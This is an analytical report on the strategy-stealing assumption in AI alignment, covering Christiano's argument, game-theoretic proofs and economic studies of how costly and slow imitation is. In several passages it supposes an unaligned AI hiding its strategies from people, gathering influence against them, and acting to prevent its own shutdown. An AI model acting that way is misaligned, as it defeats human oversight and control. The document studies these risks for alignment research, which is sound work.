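# The limits of copying a technological leader, and whether humans could match a more capable AI that way

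## The claim that humans could match a more capable AI by copying it

Firms, armies and countries that fall behind a rival often try to catch up by copying it. Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that humanity could do the same if an unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals people do not share, became better than people at planning, inventing or persuading. These arguments hold that humans could keep their position by doing whatever works for the AI, if they still held most of the world's money, land and computers at that point. Researchers in AI safety call this the strategy-stealing assumption.

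*The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave the idea its usual form with an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups with 1% each, making 100 equal parties including the AI. If every human group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, each party should expect about 1% of the influence over the long-run future, so humans together should expect about 99%. If humans instead start with half the resources, the same reasoning leaves them with about half the influence.

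The claim depends on Christiano's assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money or computing power but not a factory that can only make paperclips. Christiano adds this condition because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI with a fixed goal might start building what it wants straight away. Humans would need to adapt that plan so that it produces resources they can use for something else. Copying is easy when the strategy is to make money, because an aligned AI, one that tries to do what the people it serves want, can do exactly what the unaligned AI does and send the proceeds to those people instead.

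Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He reasons that the long-run outcome depends on what is physically achievable and on how much influence each set of preferences has. People can do little about physical limits, since present decisions might shift the settlement of space by decades, a short time on an astronomical scale. That leaves the division of influence. Influence today comes largely from resources, and most ways of gathering resources are open to anyone. He allows for exceptions. Cooperating mainly with people who share one's values works better when those values are common, so a majority can copy this policy from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament with obscure rules may also allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values and that nobody else can reproduce, and the losers could then respond only by setting up a different parliament.

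### The proofs behind the name

The mathematician John Nash devised the original strategy-stealing proof in the 1940s for the board game Hex. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken path, and Blue wins by connecting the left and right edges. A full board always contains exactly one such path, so there are no draws.

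Suppose the second player had a strategy that always wins. The first player could then claim any cell, ignore it, and follow the same strategy as if she were the second player, adapting it to her own edges of the board. If the strategy calls for a cell she already holds, she claims any other free cell. The extra cell can only help her. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Since one player must win under perfect play, it must be the first player.

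The argument works because the game is symmetric, as *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) points out, and because an extra piece does no harm. Many games lack one of these properties. In chess, a player sometimes loses only because she has to move. In modern Go, the second player usually receives compensation points, which breaks the symmetry.

This proof shows that the opponent has no winning strategy for the opening player to steal, but it doesn't show the opening player how to win. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) studied a broad class of symmetric games that includes Hex, limited to games without draws, so that the opening player certainly has a winning move. They proved that finding this move is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (technically, polynomial) amount of memory. Computer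 scientists know no efficient method for solving PSPACE-hard problems.

The construction starts with a half-played Hex position whose winner is already this hard to determine. It combines two copies of the position with two extra tokens, one for Red's side and one for Blue's, to make a new symmetric game in which taking the Blue token is a winning opening exactly when Blue wins the original position. Anyone who could find the winning opening would therefore know who wins the original position. This is a worst-case result, and in some symmetric games the winning opening is trivial to find because all openings are equivalent. Still, it shows that a player can be certain a winning strategy exists and have no practical way of finding it.

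Christiano's 99 groups come from a different piece of mathematics, Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The paper studies games in which *n* players act without seeing one another's choices and then divide a fixed total of 1. Each player's share depends on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, *X*, that may be unknown to all of them. The game is symmetric, so if players swap places, their shares swap too. Taylor proved that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever *X* turns out to be, provided it knows the policy (the probability distribution over actions) of the players outside it.

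In the proof, the majority divides itself into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, with any leftover players acting arbitrarily. Each group draws its actions independently from the minority's own distribution. The minority and the *k* − 1 groups are therefore interchangeable, so they all expect equal shares, and the minority can expect at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's example. The result is attractive because the majority needs no knowledge of *X* and no theory of why the minority's policy works. It benefits from whatever the minority knows about the world by playing the same way.

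For majorities between these fractions, the guarantee can be less than proportional. Readers of Taylor's post found a simple example. Five people each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar into a pot that the others share. Two allies who always pick different colours come out ahead of the other three, whatever those three do. If the payoffs are rescaled to add up to 1, the three get at most half of the total, although they are three-fifths of the players. They cannot protect themselves by having two of them copy the pair, because the third player bears the loss.

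Most of the conditions that these proofs require do not hold in the real world. Hex players have matching moves and see the whole board. Taylor's players choose from equivalent options and cannot shrink the total they are dividing, whereas a war can destroy much of what both sides are fighting over. Her majority must also know the minority's policy, and she remarks that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof eases the coordination problem, since each group needs to coordinate only as well as the minority does, but it does not show how to learn a policy that the minority keeps hidden.

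Another gap, which Taylor regards as a major problem, is that in reality the action that gains resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. A follower therefore has to copy how the leader turns circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not see an obvious way to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

### Having a strategy and getting it by copying

People use the same name for two different claims. The first is that an equally good strategy exists for humans, and the second is that humans can find one by watching the AI and copying it. This report calls the second claim the copying argument.

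Christiano meant the claim about existence. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked him what would happen if the unaligned AI followed a long-term strategy that the other side could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than literally observe and copy it. Wei Dai suggested the name "strategy matching", which probably would have been better.

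Christiano himself has since written that the existence of a matching plan is of little help unless people can recognise it as one. He compared the problem to that of a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily checked metrics. The company would use up everything it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and it would lose the ability to hire.

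According to the copying argument, humans can avoid this difficulty because the leader has already done the searching and its success shows which plans work. The argument holds only if five things are true.

1. The follower sees what the leader does. An AI that expects opposition has a motive to prevent this.
2. The follower understands what it sees, at least well enough to tell which actions produce the success. Some know-how never gets into words, even among people who want to share it.
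3. The follower obtains the means, which may include equipment, trained people and computing power as well as the plan.
4. The follower acts in time, while the opportunity is still open.
5. The follower gains as much from the strategy as the leader did. Threats and reckless gambles, for instance, may pay an AI better than they pay fragile humans.

The evidence on imitation, from firms that copy competitors to countries that adopt foreign machinery, bears mainly on these five premises and much less on whether a matching strategy exists. Even if such a strategy exists, humans could be unable to use it because one of the premises fails.

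The premises need not hold perfectly. If each human group in Christiano's example gained only half as much influence as the AI did from equal resources, humans would still finish with 98% of the influence (49.5 parts out of 50.5). A persistent difference in growth is much more dangerous. If the AI doubled its holdings every year and humans doubled theirs every two years, the AI would catch up in a little over 13 years, despite having started with 1%. The copying argument therefore requires humans to keep copying the AI as it advances, rather than copy it only once.

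*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) comes close to formalizing the copying argument, and is useful mainly because it shows how much the proof has to assume. In Ismail's model, the human can read the AI's source code and copy its strategy at any point in a game. The human always chooses the best possible reply, and the AI cannot predict the human's choices. Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that beats the human at some game, never loses to the human at any game, and never plays worse than an average person in the judgement of experts. Ismail proves that no AI is superhuman under these assumptions.

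The proof needs only one game, the centipede game. Two players take turns either to stop, which ends the game on terms that favour whoever stops, or to continue, which increases the amount at stake. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that each player should stop at the first chance. In experiments with long versions of the game, people mostly continue for a while and earn more by it. An AI that stopped at once would therefore do worse than average people, while one willing to continue could be exploited by a human who has read its code and knows when to stop, so neither meets the definition.

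The result is mathematically sound but offers little comfort. An AI that loses at the centipede game may still win at everything else. The result also depends on the human finding the best reply, which a less capable party would struggle to do. A chess player with a printout of a strong engine's code still cannot work out how to beat it. Ismail acknowledges how much depends on the assumptions. Without access to the code, the human is replying to a guess about the AI's strategy, and a human who does not reply optimally may lose. In both cases the AI may be superhuman.

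### Who is doing the following

How hard the five premises are to satisfy depends heavily on what help the humans have. The copying argument is weakest for unaided people, who have to see, understand and reproduce the leading AI's strategy themselves. An aligned AI that is weaker than the leader can help by monitoring it, explaining some of what it finds and doing part of the work. But the leader is still more capable than the people and their AI, and some of its strategies may be beyond them both.

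People with an equally capable aligned AI may not need to copy. Their AI can start from the same facts, run the same kind of search and reach a comparable plan without observing the other AI. Christiano's claim is most plausible in this case, and evidence about imitation is least relevant to it. The difficulty is then building such an AI. Christiano thinks the most important way his assumption could fail is if people can build smart AI but not aligned AI. A milder failure would be an aligned AI made less capable by its safety measures, such as human approval of each step.

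Equal capability also has to include capability at the goals people want to pursue. Evan Hubinger proposed a way to measure this in *Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy-Stealing*. He ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a given goal, then finds the fraction *q* such that picking at random from the top *q* does as well as the AI does. The AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ *q*, so an AI that matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits. Hubinger calls a method of building AI compatible with strategy-stealing if this number is roughly the same for every goal people might want to give the AI.

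His example of a failure is an AI that faithfully obeys Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. Pichai wants both. He might give the AI a great deal of power to make money, or competitors with similar systems might force him to, and his other aims would suffer. Hubinger thinks current training methods are biased towards goals that are easy to measure.

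Wei Dai's main objection applies even to people with very capable AI help. If an aligned AI defers to its users' wishes, it will also defer to their mistakes, including their failure to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. Wei Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person may know that the program is reaching better positions, but can't use that knowledge without handing every move to a program of their own, which plays to win regardless of its owner's ideas about how to do so.

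Christiano replied that users do not have to follow the details. They only have to want flexible influence and accept that other agents' ways of getting it might work better than their own. An AI that serves them would then adopt those ways, because they would want it to. This seems a fair answer where people can judge a result without understanding how it came about. It is weaker where they cannot, and Christiano has pointed out how quickly that happens. An account holder can check the balance on a bank statement, but not who effectively controls the account or what would happen if she tried to spend the money. People in that position are trusting the AI instead of trying to understand its strategy, so the argument again depends on the AI being aligned.

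### How far to believe it

Christiano says his own assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can reason as if it were, and then examine the ways it might fail, of which he lists eleven. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the list. One reviewer found it persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false, because an unaligned AI would have so many advantages even under close to ideal conditions. Another critic would have rewritten the ending to call the assumption more or less totally false and not worth anyone's time.

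The disagreement is partly about what the assumption is for. Christiano uses it to set a target for alignment research, which can be useful long before anyone reaches it. The target is AI good enough that people who start with most of the resources can insist on AI that serves them without losing those resources. The critics judge the assumption as a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how good humans' AI turns out to be.

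Christiano also doubts that a large human coalition would need to copy the AI in practice. A majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. A government that shuts down a data centre does not need to know how the AI inside planned to make money, or have the skill to carry out the same plan. It does need to know that the AI is there and what it threatens to do, and it has to act before the AI can prevent the shutdown.

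## What it costs, and how long it takes, to copy an innovation

A company that wants to match a rival's new product has to find out what the rival has made, pay to develop its own version, and wait until it is ready. Economists have measured all of this, mostly for American manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s. Their figures are relevant to three premises of the copying argument: that the follower sees what the leader does, obtains the means to copy it, and acts in time.

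Imitation cost is everything a follower spends to develop and introduce its copy, usually given as a share of what the innovator spent. The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first measurements in 1981, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. Their definition, which Mansfield sets out in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, includes spending on applied research, product specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, factory and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator holds a patent, it also includes the cost of inventing a way around it.

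Delay is harder to define, because it can be measured between different events. Mansfield and his co-authors measured imitation time, which runs from the start of the copier's own research to the day its product goes on sale. The imitation lag runs from the leader's introduction of a product to the follower's effective copy. The lag is longer than the imitation time if the follower starts after the leader's launch, and shorter if it starts before. Leakage ends once rivals know what the leader is doing, at which point they may not have built anything.

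### Copying 48 products

Mansfield and his co-authors collected figures on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They chose the products more or less at random from recent introductions by major firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, so the figures on copying those come from experience. The innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy the other 14. They also reported how much each of the 48 products had cost them and how long it had taken to bring to market.

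On average, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original, and for about half it took either less than 40% as long or longer than the original. Products that were expensive to copy also tended to be slow to copy. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes much of the variation in cost to three factors: the share of the innovator's spending that went on research, whether the product was a drug under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, and whether it was a new use for an existing material that another firm had patented.

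About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, even though the copy was no better than the original. In a substantial share of these cases, the innovator had a technological edge over its rivals. Mansfield says this edge often came from know-how, the better and fuller technical information that a firm builds up through long experience with related products and processes. Patents do not disclose it, and rivals cannot easily get it, at least for a while. This is probably the study's most important result for the copying argument, because it ties the cost of copying to the gap between leader and follower.

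The researchers also found that rivals were more likely to copy a successful product within four years if copying it was relatively cheap. A sample of only completed copies will therefore make copying look cheaper than it is. Including the 14 uncopied products helps correct for that, but the correction depends on how accurately innovators judged what their rivals would have to spend.

Patents often failed to prevent copying. Rivals copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying these products by a median of 11%, and that patents would have added only about 6% for the unpatented products. For two products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

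Drugs were the main exception. Patents added a median of about 30% to the cost of copying them, compared with about 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. Without a patent, a rival could often work out what a new drug contained and start making it quickly and cheaply. A few patents had much larger effects than these medians. Mansfield reports estimates for 33 products. A patent added less than 20% to the cost of imitating 23 of them, but at least doubled it for six.

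### What research managers said about their industries

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) covered far more of American manufacturing in less detail. Senior research managers in 130 lines of business completed 650 questionnaires, a response rate of 41.6%. Each manager described what was typical of an industry rather than of their own firm. This made managers more willing to answer, since they were not giving away company secrets, but it also led people in the same industry to give quite different answers.

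The managers estimated the cost and time needed to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have "a significant impact on the market" with the copy. They chose from ranges, and gave the cost as a percentage of the innovator's research and development (R&D) spending. Mansfield's ratio also includes spending on factories and marketing, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. The table uses the median answer from each line of business.

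| Type of new product | Most common cost of a copy, as a share of the innovator's R&D cost | Most common time to copy | Lines of business, out of 127, where a copy would cost more than 100% or could not be ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 42 |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 5 |

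Results for new manufacturing processes were similar, though most kinds were slightly more expensive and slower to copy than the corresponding products. Important innovations are the hardest to copy. In a third of the lines of business, a follower either could not duplicate a major patented product in time or would have to spend more on it than the innovator had spent on R&D.

Levin and colleagues found in their survey, as Mansfield's study had, that patents matter most in drugs. They calculated that patents raised the cost of copying a drug by 40 percentage points, compared with 7 to 15 points for major electronics products. Some products, including guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, were expensive to copy even though patents gave them little protection. This is probably because they are complicated, which makes reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn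 how it works) expensive.

Managers also estimated how many firms could duplicate an innovation. They usually answered three to five firms for a major new product or process, and six to ten for a typical one. In 27 of 129 lines of business, the median answer for a major new product was two firms or none. These estimates raise a problem for Christiano's example, in which 99 human groups all gain influence as effectively as the AI does. If only a few groups can make the copy, the others depend on them to share it, and those few may prefer to keep the advantage.

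Managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, a firm's own independent research had the highest average, at 5.0, followed by reverse engineering at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the rival's researchers, reading publications or attending technical meetings, and studying patents all scored about 4, while conversations with the rival's employees scored 3.6. One manager explained that working out in-house what a competitor has done can also help a firm's other projects. This reliance on independent research probably helps to explain why copies are expensive, since a follower that learns this way repeats some of the leader's work.

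Firms' own research also came first for manufacturing processes, at 4.8, but reverse engineering dropped to 4.1. Anyone can buy a product and take it apart, whereas a process stays inside the factory. Many strategies that people might want to copy from an AI, such as its way of doing research or running a business, look more like processes, because outsiders would see the results and have to infer the method.

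### How quickly information gets out

Rivals usually know about an innovation well before they can match it. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

These figures suggest that secrecy accounts for only part of the one to three years that managers usually said it took to duplicate a major innovation. Much of the rest is spent making the copy. The premise that followers can see what the leader does therefore holds up fairly well for ordinary companies. However, these companies have to sell their products to strangers, which an AI hiding a plan from people would not have to do.

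Scientific findings seem to take longer to spread between firms, although the evidence is of a different kind. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) studied citations among papers published between 1981 and 1999, including 230,000 papers from 200 American companies with large research budgets. When one company's paper cited another's, the most common gap was 3.3 years. The gap was 3.0 years for companies citing university papers and 4.8 years for patents held by the same companies.

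In their model, the chance that a later paper cites an earlier one after *L* years is roughly proportional to *L*e^(−β*L*). It rises while news of the result spreads and falls as the result becomes dated. The most common gap is 1/β years and the average gap is about 2/β, so a most common gap of 3.3 years implies an average of about 6.6.

These numbers are consistent with the one-year figure for leakage, because a citation appears only after somebody has used a result in their own research and published it. Even when companies cited their own papers, the most common gap was 1.8 years, so only about a year and a half of the 3.3 years comes from learning from somebody else. Adams and colleagues suspect that part of this is waiting for journals. Science in a given field took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries as the fastest, and it moved faster in industries whose firms did a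 lot of research.

### A follower's bill and delivery date

Suppose a leader spends $100 million over five years to bring a new product to market. At Mansfield's average ratios, a copy costs $65 million and takes three and a half years. If the follower starts one year after the launch, once it has learned how the product works, its copy goes on sale four and a half years after the original.

The ratios vary widely, so this forecast is very imprecise. About half of the products in the sample had cost ratios between 0.40 and 0.90, which would mean a cost of $40 million to $90 million. About half had time ratios between 0.40 and 1.00, which would put the copy on sale three to six years after the launch. The follower also has about a one-in-seven chance of saving no money.

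Followers can shorten the lag by starting early. Suppose the leader spends two years on research before deciding to develop the product, and the follower hears of this decision 18 months later. If the follower begins then and still needs three and a half years, it finishes two years after the leader's launch, within the range most managers gave for major innovations. This calculation is optimistic, because the follower would start without a finished product to examine and so might need longer, and the leader might abandon the project after the follower had committed money to it.

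A follower that waits for the launch lags the leader by *d* + 0.7*T*, where *T* is the length of the leader's project and *d* is the time needed to learn how the product works. If *T* is five years and *d* is one, the copy arrives six months before the leader could finish another project of the same length. If the leader's projects take only two years, the copy arrives about five months after the leader's next product, because learning how the product works still takes a year.

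Even this assumes that the follower speeds up whenever the leader does. That may be reasonable among similar firms, since a simple product is quick for everyone to develop. It is much less reasonable when the leader is fast because it is more capable. If an AI finished a five-year project in one year, its speed would not enable its human rivals to copy the result in eight months.

### Different followers and later periods

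How much a follower saves by using outside technology also depends on how well it uses that technology. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) compared 30 Japanese firms, each with an American firm in the same industry and of roughly the same size. Each firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products based on its own technology and on those based on outside technology. Many of the latter imitated other firms' products in important ways.

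The Japanese firms took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less money when they used outside technology than when they used their own. The American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much either way. Outside technology saved them something during development, but they spent just as much bringing the product to market. Mansfield attributes this partly to the American firms' heavy spending on marketing, while Japanese firms were more likely to adapt the product technically and make it much cheaper to produce.

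These figures compare a firm's own projects with each other, not a copier with the original innovator, so they cannot replace the 0.65 ratio. They do show that two firms of similar size in the same industry can get very different value from others' ideas. Japanese firms may also have had more knowledge from rivals to use. Cohen, Goto and colleagues (2002), in *R&D spillovers, patents and the incentives to innovate*, surveyed research laboratories in both countries and found that more knowledge passed between rivals in Japan, and that patents played a larger part in spreading it.

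Two other studies tracked delays over longer periods and found opposite results. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on the US market before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first.

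More recent evidence comes from *Changing Appropriability Conditions and Technological Opportunities of Innovation in Japan*, in which Nagata, Goto and Ohnishi compared surveys of Japanese manufacturers from 1994 and 2020. The imitation lag had become considerably longer, and rivals had become less important as a source of information. The researchers see this as a sign that competition over innovation has weakened. If they are right, part of the increase in the lag may have occurred because firms were trying less hard to copy one another, rather than because copying had become harder. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that copying keeps getting faster.

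### How far the figures stretch

Nearly all of the cost figures are managers' estimates. Commenting on the survey by Levin and colleagues, the economist Zvi Griliches doubted whether one person's rating of 5 meant the same as another's. That is a fair objection to the ratings of learning methods, but it applies less to the questions about cost and time, because their answers have units. Even so, managers in the same industry disagreed so much about cost that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level, though the differences in time mostly were. The survey and Mansfield's study used different methods, so it is somewhat reassuring that both put the usual cost of a copy at a large fraction of the original's.

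The omission of failed copies is a more serious gap. Richard Gilbert, another commentator on the survey, pointed out that it could not include potential competitors that had gone out of business. Mansfield's 34 copied products have a similar limitation, since each had at least one imitator that reached the market. An average taken from successful copies leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, which a follower would also have to budget for.

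Mansfield and his co-authors counted only legal copying. A thief with the leader's designs could skip some of the research and would not need to invent around patents. Stolen designs would help less with the products that were most expensive to copy, because the know-how behind them was often not written down in a form a rival could use.

The followers in these studies were also close to the leaders in ability. Mansfield's copiers were competitors in the same industries, with their own laboratories, engineers and factories. The firms that Levin and colleagues approached were all publicly traded, and spent either more than 1% of their sales or more than $35 million a year on R&D. Yet managers thought only a few firms could duplicate a major innovation. The 65% figure is therefore roughly what a capable rival pays, and is of little use for estimating the costs of a follower that is far behind.

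A wide gap in ability need not make every copy expensive. People could probably manufacture a drug that an AI had designed, even if they could never have designed it themselves, because a chemist can analyse the molecule. Copying the AI's way of discovering drugs would be much more like the cases where the innovator's know-how made copying no cheaper than innovating, and these studies give no upper limit on the cost.

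## Appropriability, or how leaders keep the gains from an innovation

Who profits from an innovation depends on more than the cost of copying it. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece gives the example of Royal Crown, a small American drinks company that was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola followed almost at once, and Royal Crown got little lasting benefit from either idea. If Coca-Cola had launched diet cola first, Royal Crown could presumably have copied it just as quickly, but Coca-Cola would still have made most of the sales.

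Appropriability is how much of the gains from an innovation the innovator can keep. It was low for Royal Crown and would have been high for Coca-Cola, although the drink was equally easy to copy in both cases. An innovator can also lose much of the gain from something nobody can copy. Teece describes foreign governments that close their markets, so that the innovator has to license its technology to local firms. The governments then stop those firms from bidding against one another for the licence.

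The fifth premise of the copying argument, that the follower gains as much from a strategy as the leader did, therefore needs its own evidence. Copiers also do not receive everything that an innovator loses, because prices usually fall when copies appear and customers get much of the benefit. People who copied an AI's products might earn little from them and still limit how much the AI could earn.

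### How firms say they keep the gains

Levin and colleagues asked the research managers in their survey to rate how well six methods protected the competitive advantage of a new process or product, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant very effective.

| Method | Average rating for new processes | Average rating for new products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
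| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Lead time is an innovator's head start before copies arrive, and moving down the learning curve means cutting costs through production experience. Managers rated both well above patents as ways to keep the gains from an innovation. They rated secrecy higher for processes than for products, which firms want customers to see.

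Patents worked best for chemicals. Among the 18 industries with at least ten respondents, drugs was the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every other method of keeping the gains from an innovation. Levin and colleagues think patents work better for chemicals because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, and much harder to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in much the same way.

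Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a 1994 survey that asked American industrial laboratories what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected over the previous three years. 1,478 laboratories responded. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, give the averages. For products, they were 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. For processes, they were 38% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 23% for patents. Firms often used several methods on the same innovation; a chemical company, for example, might patent some elements and keep others secret.

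Industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on their manufacturing, sales and service capabilities. The link was so close that Cohen and colleagues treat them as a single strategy. This makes sense, because a head start is worth more to a firm that can produce and sell in quantity.

The clearest change since the earlier survey was the rise of secrecy. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that both surveys covered, using only large firms from their own sample. For products, secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. Patents also rose for products, from seven industries to 12. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but the new wording does not seem to favour secrecy, since Japanese managers who answered the 1994 questions rated it lowest of the major methods. The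 researchers did not know why secrecy had grown so much. American firms had also become more worried about what patents reveal. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used US Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015, which sampled more than 40,000 businesses a year. Only 5% of American businesses considered utility patents, the ordinary kind for inventions, somewhat or very important, compared with 14% for trade secrets. Both figures are low because most businesses do no research. In the raw sample, where about half of the firms did research, the figures were 35% for patents and 52% for trade secrets. The 1.4% of firms that obtain patents nevertheless carry out 87% of private research and development. Larger firms rated every kind of legal protection as more important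 than smaller firms did, while a firm's age made little difference.

In the census surveys, secrecy stayed ahead of patents. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, has since found the same order among companies that perform or fund research. Its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* reports that 45.5% of these companies rated trade secrets very important in 2022, compared with 28.1% for utility patents. In its table for 2018, the figures were 51.7% and 31.3%. The census surveys did not cover lead time, manufacturing or sales, so they cannot show whether the methods that managers rated highest in the 1980s still come first.

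In the 2022 results for finance and insurance, 80% of companies rated trade secrets very important, while only 6% said the same of utility patents. Christiano treats making money as the easy case for copying, but companies that specialise in it rely heavily on hiding how they do it, and an unaligned AI could do the same. It would also lose fairly little if human courts refused to enforce its patents, because lead time and production experience, which managers rated higher than patents, do not depend on a court.

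### Complementary assets and the CT scanner

The chapter that mentions Royal Crown is a revised version of Teece's 1986 account of who profits from innovation. Teece starts by observing that an invention earns nothing until somebody makes it, sells it and supports the people who use it. The factories, distribution and service networks that do this are complementary assets. Owning them matters most when a technology is easy to copy, because many firms then have the invention but only some have the assets needed to profit from it.

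Some complementary assets are generic, like the ordinary machinery that makes running shoes. An innovator can hire them from many suppliers and keep most of the profit. Other assets are specialised to the innovation. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops had little use without the engine. Suppliers are reluctant to build specialised assets for an unproven invention, and a firm that already owns them can demand a large share of the profit. Teece argues that if the technology is easy to copy and existing firms have a complete monopoly of the specialised assets, those firms could conceivably take all the profit.

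His main example is the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, did the early research in the late 1960s, and EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. The machine was much more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, so hospitals needed extensive training and servicing. EMI had no organisation to provide this support, could not easily hire one, and was slow to see how much the support mattered. The scanner also had only limited legal protection, and rivals could take one apart and copy its essential features.

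Two of those rivals, General Electric (GE) and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for reliability and service. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI as the market leader, and GE soon overtook Technicare. EMI was also unlucky, because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for expensive medical equipment, and the market shrank. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by another British company, Thorn. GE later bought the scanner business. EMI continued to receive royalties, but most of the profit went to other companies.

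Followers can also benefit from the leader's mistakes. The British manufacturer de Havilland brought its Comet jet airliner into service more than six years before Boeing's 707. The Comet's design had technical and commercial flaws, but de Havilland had invested too much money in it and lost too much of its reputation to switch to a design like Boeing's. Teece thinks followers have a particularly good chance when, as here, an industry has not yet settled on a standard design.

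Teece chose these cases to illustrate how innovators lose, so they do not show how often it happens. He also thinks EMI could probably have avoided its fate by partnering with a company like Siemens. Still, his general idea has lasted. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, identify the strength of an innovator's protection and the ownership of specialised complementary assets as the two main influences on how much the innovator earns.

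This favors the humans in Christiano's example, who start with 99% of the resources. If an AI designs a valuable drug, it needs hospitals to test the drug, factories to make it and doctors to prescribe it, and humans control all of these. They could copy the drug and sell it themselves. Even if they could not copy it, they could protect their position by demanding a large share of the profit in return for their help.

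However, owning most of the assets gives people little bargaining power if they compete with one another. An AI that needs a factory has to make a deal with only one of the 99 human groups. If many of them have suitable factories, they will underbid each other until the AI keeps most of the profit.

The assets also have to suit the innovation. EMI was a large company, but its businesses in records, films and advanced electronics did not equip it to train and support hospitals. Factories and farmland might similarly be of little use to humans against an AI whose strategy depended mainly on computing power.

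A leader whose technology is hard to copy also has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. In the meantime, the owners of those assets can become dependent on the leader. Teece gives the example of companies that license petrochemical processes. The licensor supplies a catalyst whose most important properties come from its physical structure, which a licensee cannot learn to reproduce by analysing the catalyst. A licensee that breaks the contract may lose its supply and have to close the plant. People who built factories around an AI's designs could become dependent on the AI in a similar way.

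### The learning curve

A leader can also gain an advantage by making more of a product than anyone else. In many industries, the cost of making one more unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number produced doubles. This percentage is the learning rate, *r*. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the *Q*th unit costs *C*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*), where *b* = −log₂(1 − *r*). A learning rate of 20% gives a *b* of about 0.32.

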